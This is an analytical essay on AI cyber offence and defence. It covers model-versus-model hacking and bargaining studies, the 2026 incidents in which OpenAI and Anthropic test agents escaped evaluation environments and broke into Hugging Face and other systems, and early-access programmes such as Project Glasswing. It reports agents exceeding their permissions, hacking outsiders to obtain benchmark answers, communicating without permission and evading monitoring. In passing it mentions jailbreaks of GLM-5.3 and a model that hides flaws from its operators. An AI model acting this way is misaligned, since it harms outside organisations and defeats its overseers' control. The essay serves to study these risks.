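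However, on the large network the defenders won by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. A shop or a hospital cannot defend itself that way for long, and it would not count as a success under Balassone and colleagues' stricter definitions. In the military exercise, much of alias2-mini's defense came from protections that were already in place.

The company exercise required more judgement, and the smaller, weaker model, Alias2-mini, failed it. Alias2-mini and Opus 4.6 each had a 30-minute head start as defenders. Alias2-mini detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 left in place. But it did not change the passwords, and it locked itself out of systems it was supposed to protect. The attacker took over as many computers as it had when there was no defender.

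Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, so this unfavourable result is more credible than the favourable ones. The two defenders differ in size and purpose as well as age. A recent model one generation behind Opus 4.6 might have done better in the company exercise.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

People can lose a negotiation without realising it. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees each had $100 to spend and let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and then the agents posted offers and haggled without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged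 goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, but they did not know which run was real or how the runs differed until the end.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model improved the price by 12 or 13 per cent for either side. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Telling the agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

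The people with worse agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. A couple of dollars may also matter little to someone glad to be rid of an old bicycle, so people might be quicker to notice a bad deal on a house.

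Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation, so the experiment measures a difference in size. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included wider gaps between models. Nine models bargained over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property, with five different budgets for the buyer. One comparison treated DeepSeek-R1 as strong, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak, and used only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Weak sellers took in 7 to 14 per cent less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. Weak buyers paid a strong seller only 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did.

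The role mattered as well as the model. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, replacing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, replacing the buyer's model changed it by at most 2.6 points. This may be because both sides knew the retail price, which gave even a weak buyer a reasonable upper limit. The second-hand goods in Project Deal had no such price, and weak buyers there lost more. A published price may therefore protect a buyer better than a more capable agent would.

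Weak agents also made mistakes that owners could prevent without a better model. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its buyer's spending limit in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A payment system that refuses any purchase above the limit would prevent this, however persuasive the seller's model was. Some agents also told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price.

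Losses of this size are not a defeat, but they can add up. Someone who put all their money through 35 trades in a row and lost 2 per cent each time would have about half of it left. Since the simulated buyers had no human owners, Zhu and colleagues could not test whether anyone would have noticed the losses.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The Elo formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) provides a clear counterexample. The paper describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which would put it about 600 points ahead by the formula. Yet the program does not play Go well, and wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

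Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness remained even after KataGo was trained further against the attack.

This gives some hope to a defender with a weaker model, but it depends on access to the stronger one. Wang and colleagues developed their attack by training against KataGo itself. Outsiders cannot practise against an unreleased model, while the laboratory that owns it can practise against every model its opponents can buy. Secrecy therefore deprives the weaker side of one of its best chances, though perhaps not completely. The attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs it had not been trained against, so a trick that works on a public model might also work on its unreleased successor, especially if the developer built both in similar ways.

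### Skill, computing power and position

A gap of one generation is most likely to decide an attack when one step is impossible for the older model, as with the exploits Opus 4.6 failed to write. If the older model sometimes succeeds, its owner can buy more attempts or let it work for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its simulated networks kept rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. An attacker therefore has to spend 100 times as much to get two such improvements. A rival laboratory might pay that to make up for an older model, but most criminals could not.

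An attacker can also wait for open models to catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that, on AISI's simulated networks, models that anyone can download are about seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI considers this estimate less reliable than its shorter one for narrower hacking tasks, because it rests on fewer tests.

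Whatever model it uses, a defender knows the network, holds the passwords and can start work before the attacker arrives. In the contests with alias2-mini, these advantages were enough whenever the task was to close off a network in advance, but not when the defender had to respond to an intruder in a working company. A weaker AI model is therefore best used for preparation, as the Lag-Attack-Defence model also implies, and a stronger AI model is most valuable in a live response.

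### The missing experiment

To test the objection directly, researchers would take two successive models from one laboratory and have each attack networks defended by each, in all four combinations, while the networks' services have to stay available. They would then compare how often the newer attacker beats the older defender with how often it beats the newer one. The difference is how much more often a defender loses when it is one generation behind.

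Each existing study leaves out part of this question. Balassone and colleagues used equal models, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared models of very different sizes. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) studied teams of AI agents that guard an area against flying intruders. Some defenders used a near-frontier model, but every intruder used a cheap one. This design compares defenders fairly but omits the case in which the attacker has the better model.

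Researchers would also need about 100 matches that produce a winner to detect a 100-point Elo advantage four times out of five, or about 27 to detect a 200-point advantage. The hacking competitions had between 6 and 11. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would make them suitable for this experiment. Outsiders could then run it with released models, although safeguards might make the attacking model refuse.

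## Incidents in which unreleased models broke into outside systems

Nobody has run that experiment, but something like it happened by accident in 2026. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, AI agents left the test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. Some of the agents ran on unreleased models, and the organisations had no models stronger than the best public ones to defend themselves with.

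### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify whose system it was. The company thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. It did not mention the possibility that the system used a laboratory's unreleased model.

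Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on both models to measure their full ability.

The agents attacked Hugging Face in case it stored the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of 898 problems that OpenAI had set them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the problems had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found an answer that OpenAI's grading program would accept, so the attack did not raise their scores. They had wrongly assumed that the program also checked their method.

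The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the programs that process users' datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys, including some for Hugging Face's internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

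Hugging Face found no sign that the intruding models had tampered with the models and datasets its users see, and confirmed that its published software was clean. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. The attack did no permanent damage to Hugging Face's defences, unlike a completed attack in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. It caused a loss of private data and a lot of work, but Hugging Face recovered, so the incident is evidence for the claim about damage but not for the claim about dominance.

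### Who noticed, and with what tools

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several suspicious signals together revealed the intrusion. This probably happened on Monday 13 July, the last day OpenAI found activity there, after the agents had been active for most of a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that both staffing and technology had slowed its response.

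To work out what the intruder had done, the company first gave the records to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the company could run on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They said this work would usually take days.

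An open model was therefore good enough for the investigation, even though the attacker had a stronger one. The commercial models refused to help, a problem defenders can face however small the gap in ability between their models and the attacker's. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders only after the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the lack of access did delay his staff in this case.

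OpenAI was slower, although it owned the attacking model. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about its own network led it to the agents, and the next day it found that the credentials they had stolen matched those missing from Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. After another alert on 27 June, the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also attacked OpenAI itself and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

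This last attack counts against a simple form of the objection, which holds that the outcome of a contest depends mainly on the strength of the defender's model. A stronger model protects a network only if someone has set it to monitor that network. OpenAI had the strongest model involved and still lost control of a cluster. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for customers would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not switched that monitoring on for the test.

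### How much the unreleased model mattered

The released and unreleased models took part under similar conditions, so they can be roughly compared. The internal model found the main way into Hugging Face and did most of the damage. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated an attack the internal model had already worked out, but failed when it tried to extend its access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data.

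The comparison favours the internal model, but it is not a fair test. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale but says it had trained the internal one for persistence and for working with other agents. During that training, some agents had learned to communicate without permission. The difference in performance seems to have come more from this training than from model size, and outsiders would not have seen it by comparing size or computing power.

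The large number of agents also helped the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if each of the 700 had only a 1 per cent chance of finding a way in, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, and the rest could have used the same way in because the agents shared what they found. Somebody with a weaker model and enough money might have managed the same. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

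### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) groups these six runs into three incidents, each involving a different model and victim. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation.

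| Model | Available outside Anthropic | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Carried on, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | A security company's credentials and some of its other systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | No | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

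Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to the security company, which installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour.

By 30 July, when Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic first contacted the organisations on 27 July, so at least one of them waited 88 days or more to hear about it. Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, although a single day's search was enough to find all three. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring.

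These incidents give the objection less support than the attack on Hugging Face does. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, caused the most serious harm, and the unreleased model was the only one to stop on its own. All three used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The victims could probably have found these weaknesses with a model they could already buy, or with ordinary scanning software. However, they could not buy Claude without its usual safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked all of this behaviour in the public versions.

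Hugging Face used AI to watch for intruders and noticed one, while the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice theirs. AI monitoring may not be the reason for the difference, because Anthropic does not say what monitoring those organizations had, and six test runs produce much less suspicious activity than 700 agents.

### The PHP flaws

In a case from October 2026, defenders faced attackers who showed no sign of having an unreleased model. The attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

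The flaws in PHP were more than a decade old. An external security audit flagged one of them in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and PHP's small team of developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. This year, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The developers began taking the problem seriously in August, after an outside review by AI companies, and prepared a fix in private.

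The news leaked before the developers had released the fix. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the leak to someone who did not know the information was confidential. The developers released the fix on 21 October, earlier than planned, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed it.

Some attackers were quicker. Amazon found an attempt from 17 October in the records of its decoy servers, according to a company statement quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The security company OffSeq recorded its first attempt about 16 hours before the fix, but saw attempts from only nine internet addresses in its first 48 hours of observations (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks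 (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

The outcome looks somewhat worse now. OffSeq has since listed confirmed attacks on real targets, including equipment from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and says millions of servers are still vulnerable. Security professionals now call the month "Black October". On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, because a successful response to a real emergency also leaves few victims.

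PHP's developers had at least seven weeks between the August warning and the fix, and the first known attack came four days before the fix. In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the defenders started first. Hugging Face had no such warning. Someone with better tools may be able to exploit a flaw that looks harmless to people with today's tools. If a hostile owner of an unreleased model had been the first to turn the PHP flaws into a working attack, the attacker would have started first, and the 2024 audit would have given website owners little reason to worry.

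However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of a hidden model, because the PHP case also differed in other ways. The whole industry was on alert, and a fix was ready within days of the leak.

### How far the incidents generalise

None of the agents was trying to seize power or do lasting harm. An attacker with such a goal could have used the same access to destroy data or stayed hidden for months, so the incidents understate the damage an unreleased model could do. They also make detection look easier than it would be against an intruder who hid more carefully. But OpenAI and Anthropic had instructed these models to hack and had removed safeguards first. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would attack outsiders during ordinary internal work, and estimates based on them will probably be too high.

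The victims were not expecting an attack, and the one on Hugging Face came at a weekend. A bank or power company that prepares for skilled intruders would probably do better, so the incidents exaggerate the danger to such organisations. Most hospitals and small firms are usually unprepared, so the incidents do not exaggerate the danger to them.

Outsiders know only about the cases that companies have found and disclosed. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic found its three only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and other laboratories may not have looked as hard. The missing cases are likely to include the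 stealthiest intrusions. But companies have little reason to announce attacks that failed, so the disclosed cases make success look more common than it is. In Anthropic's records, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in.

Even for the best-documented case, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings of May and June or most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. Outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish about those events.

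## Field evidence on early access for cyber defenders

Hugging Face got special access to OpenAI's models only after OpenAI's agents had broken into its network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public had a comparable model. The project is the best-documented test of whether delaying a model's release can work as an adaptation buffer.

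### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic withheld the model because it could build complete, sophisticated attacks without human help. It was the first model able to do so, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), adds that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, and wanted engineers to repair the most important software first.

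| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Glasswing with about 50 organisations | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more | 56 |
| 9 June | General release of Claude Fable 5, which blocks most hacking-related work | 63 |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 | 136 |
| About 28 August | The Chinese laboratory Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
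| 6 October | Security professionals in general can apply for Mythos 5.1 | 182 |

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

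The June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model, so none had access for more than a week before the general release.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it still lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 seven days later by accepting less precise safeguards, so the public model also refused many legitimate requests from defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) opened Mythos 5 to business customers in August, but only for scanning code they own. Only a small group could use the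 model directly until October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited other security professionals to apply. Attackers and defenders could both download GLM-5.3, a model of similar hacking ability, more than five weeks before most defenders could apply to use Mythos 5 directly.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. By October the total had passed 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That total does not show how many flaws the partners repaired.

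More detail is available on open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and its online dashboard, which Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) quoted at the time. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

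| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repairs Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower figure. It counts 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and calls the result a "staggering failure".

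The ledger probably misses many repairs. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it listed 202 in September, when the dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck's search found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, more than twice the number of repairs in the ledger. But even by the highest count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known repair.

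By November, outside reviewers had confirmed 94 per cent of the candidate flaws they had checked. However, Claude's severity ratings were often too high. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of one set of flaws high or critical, whereas the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that many of the repairs arrived in time.

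The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched by May and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since describing them would help attackers, but it could reconcile its totals without describing any flaws.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

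When Claude finds a flaw in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether somebody has already fixed it and writes a report. The maintainers, often volunteers, then design and release a patch, which every user has to install. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 75 patches for 530 serious reports at the time, unless most of the reports were very recent or the average covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slowest ones.

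Human review is an even tighter bottleneck. Between 26 August and 2 November, outside reviewers checked 1,368 candidates, or about 20 a day. From 8 September to 2 November, Claude found 11,813 new ones, or about 215 a day. At 20 reviews a day, the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November would take more than four years to review, even if Claude found no more.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes one way round this. Projects that sign up for its free OSS Scanner receive reports that no human has checked. This removes the wait for human review but gives maintainers more to sort through. According to VulnCheck, the developers of the program curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess.

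Companies that own their code patch it much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. That is over three times as many as the open-source repairs Anthropic knew of after seven months of Glasswing. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code without relying on volunteers. For patching, defenders needed more staff more than they needed a stronger model, which counts against the idea that they are held back mainly by the strength of their AI.

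Slow repair is more dangerous when many people have capable models, because somebody else may find the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic will therefore shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline from January 2027, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45, with more time for software that is hard to update, such as power-station controls. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but if they miss it, attackers can learn of a flaw that is still open. The policy makes sense only if attackers would probably have found the flaw soon anyway.

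### The forecast of 6 to 12 months

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI arguably had such a model already. It had released GPT-5.5 in April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. The Decoder rated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, roughly level with Mythos on attack tests. Both OpenAI models had safeguards or restricted access.

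The first comparable model without effective safeguards arrived less than three months after the forecast. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain the difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple tricks to get past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but they also quote a US government assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking.

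The first such model therefore arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast. It is still open whether "many" companies will have one by June 2027. Recent trends would have given a better estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that June's GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. Adding 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives August to November.

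There is less evidence of the wave of attacks that Anthropic feared. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

### What a head start is worth

The first partners had 143 days before attackers could download GLM-5.3, and the June group had at most 87. If attackers had defeated Fable 5's safeguards on its first day, the first partners would have had only 63 days.

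Suppose defenders need 14 days to find a flaw, 30 to review and report it, and 14 to write the patch. The patch is then ready on day 58. Suppose also that, from then on, half of the systems that are still open install it every 30 days. The 14 days for the patch match Anthropic's average, and the other figures are assumptions. After a head start of *H* days, where *H* is at least 58,

share of systems still open = 0.5^((*H* − 58) ÷ 30)

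The first row of the table uses these figures, and each of the others changes one of them.

| Share still open when attackers get the model | 63 days | 87 days | 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 89% | 51% | 14% |
| Defenders find the flaw at once | 64% | 37% | 10% |
| Review takes 90 days instead of 30 | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Half of the open systems update every 7 days | 61% | 6% | under 0.1% |
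| One system in ten never updates | 90% | 56% | 23% |

With 143 days, instant discovery lowers the share by only four percentage points, while slow review raises it by 42 points. Automatic updates help far more than a faster search. A stronger model still matters for flaws that weaker models miss altogether.

Starting earlier would also have helped. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement. If the partners had joined at the start of that period, they would have had 185 days, and the share in the first row would have fallen from 14 to 5 per cent. But Anthropic would have had to share a model it had barely tested.

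These percentages are for a single flaw, and an attacker needs only one way in. If a hospital runs five programs with one such flaw each, and each flaw has a 14 per cent chance of still being open, the chance that at least one is open is 53 per cent. The real figure would be lower if hospitals that install one update promptly tend to install the others promptly too. Patches also carry a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Systems that have not been updated may then be in more danger than before the patch came out, even from attackers with weaker models.

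### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admits many more people. In April the company was expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The company also offered $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's commitment (Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*).

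OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone can use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Defenders who pass a check of their identity and purpose get the same model with fewer refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, is for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI first offered it to defenders of critical infrastructure. Users of the more permissive models need phishing-resistant logins.

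OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. For a vetted defender, it writes the program and sets up a test server, but it will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test on a live website.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so its programme gives defenders no head start in ability. Glasswing, by contrast, gave a few organisations a stronger model months before others had it. Fewer refusals are still valuable to defenders. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, needed a commercial model that would read records of a real attack, and vetted access is designed for that kind of work.

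Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's design. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its verification programme into three levels. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers tasks such as monitoring networks and analysing malware. Only organisations can get the level that covers test attacks, and all participants must let Anthropic retain their data (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026)).

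### Whom early access protects, and from whom

Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need such tools. Most countries had no participant. Repairs to shared software can also protect people outside the programme. For example, Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and everyone who installs the patch benefits. But shared repairs don't fix a hospital's weak passwords or the software it wrote for itself.

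Anthropic has since tried to reach such places indirectly. Security companies can build Mythos 5 into their products, so a customer receives a patch or a warning but cannot give the model instructions. In October Anthropic also began sending models and engineers to firms that protect power grids and water systems. Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how those firms will install fixes without interrupting service.

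A private company also decided whose software was critical. It had a commercial interest in the choice, since three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A neutral body would probably have picked them too, because so much of the world depends on their software. Cases such as a small country's tax office or a rival AI company are harder, and public criteria with a right of appeal would treat them more fairly than invitations do.

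Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each organisation had a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 22 per cent with 50 independent organisations and 63 per cent with 200. Partners use the model remotely and never hold its weights, so Anthropic can close a stolen account. A stolen list of unpatched flaws would do more lasting harm, as the stolen EternalBlue exploit did.

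The partners are ahead of the public but still behind Anthropic, which by mid-July had Model 2, a model somewhat better than anything it offered them. This gap hardly matters against criminals, since the partners need only match what criminals can get. But it matters a great deal if someone steals the newest internal model, or if the danger comes from the laboratory or the model itself.

Glasswing offers limited protection in those cases. No attacker can exploit a repaired flaw, not even a model that has escaped from Anthropic. But a newer internal model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and a model working against its operators could deliberately leave flaws out of its reports. Anthropic also holds a list of more than 30,000 unreviewed candidate flaws in other people's software, which would be useful to anyone who gained control of the company's systems.

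## Early access for governments

The companies in Project Glasswing can fix their own software, but only a government can order others to fix theirs or restrict a model, for example through export controls. To do either in time, officials need to examine a model before it is in general use. American and British officials test some models at that stage, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

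### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government centre, now called CAISI, test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other leading companies or provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers may give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can measure abilities that refusals would mask in the public version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

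By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, so officials can examine systems that the public cannot. But the total does not show how capable those models were or how long before release CAISI tested them.

Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, also relies on voluntary access and has sometimes seen models early. In September 2025, Anthropic said government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI publishes some of its findings. In August 2026, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

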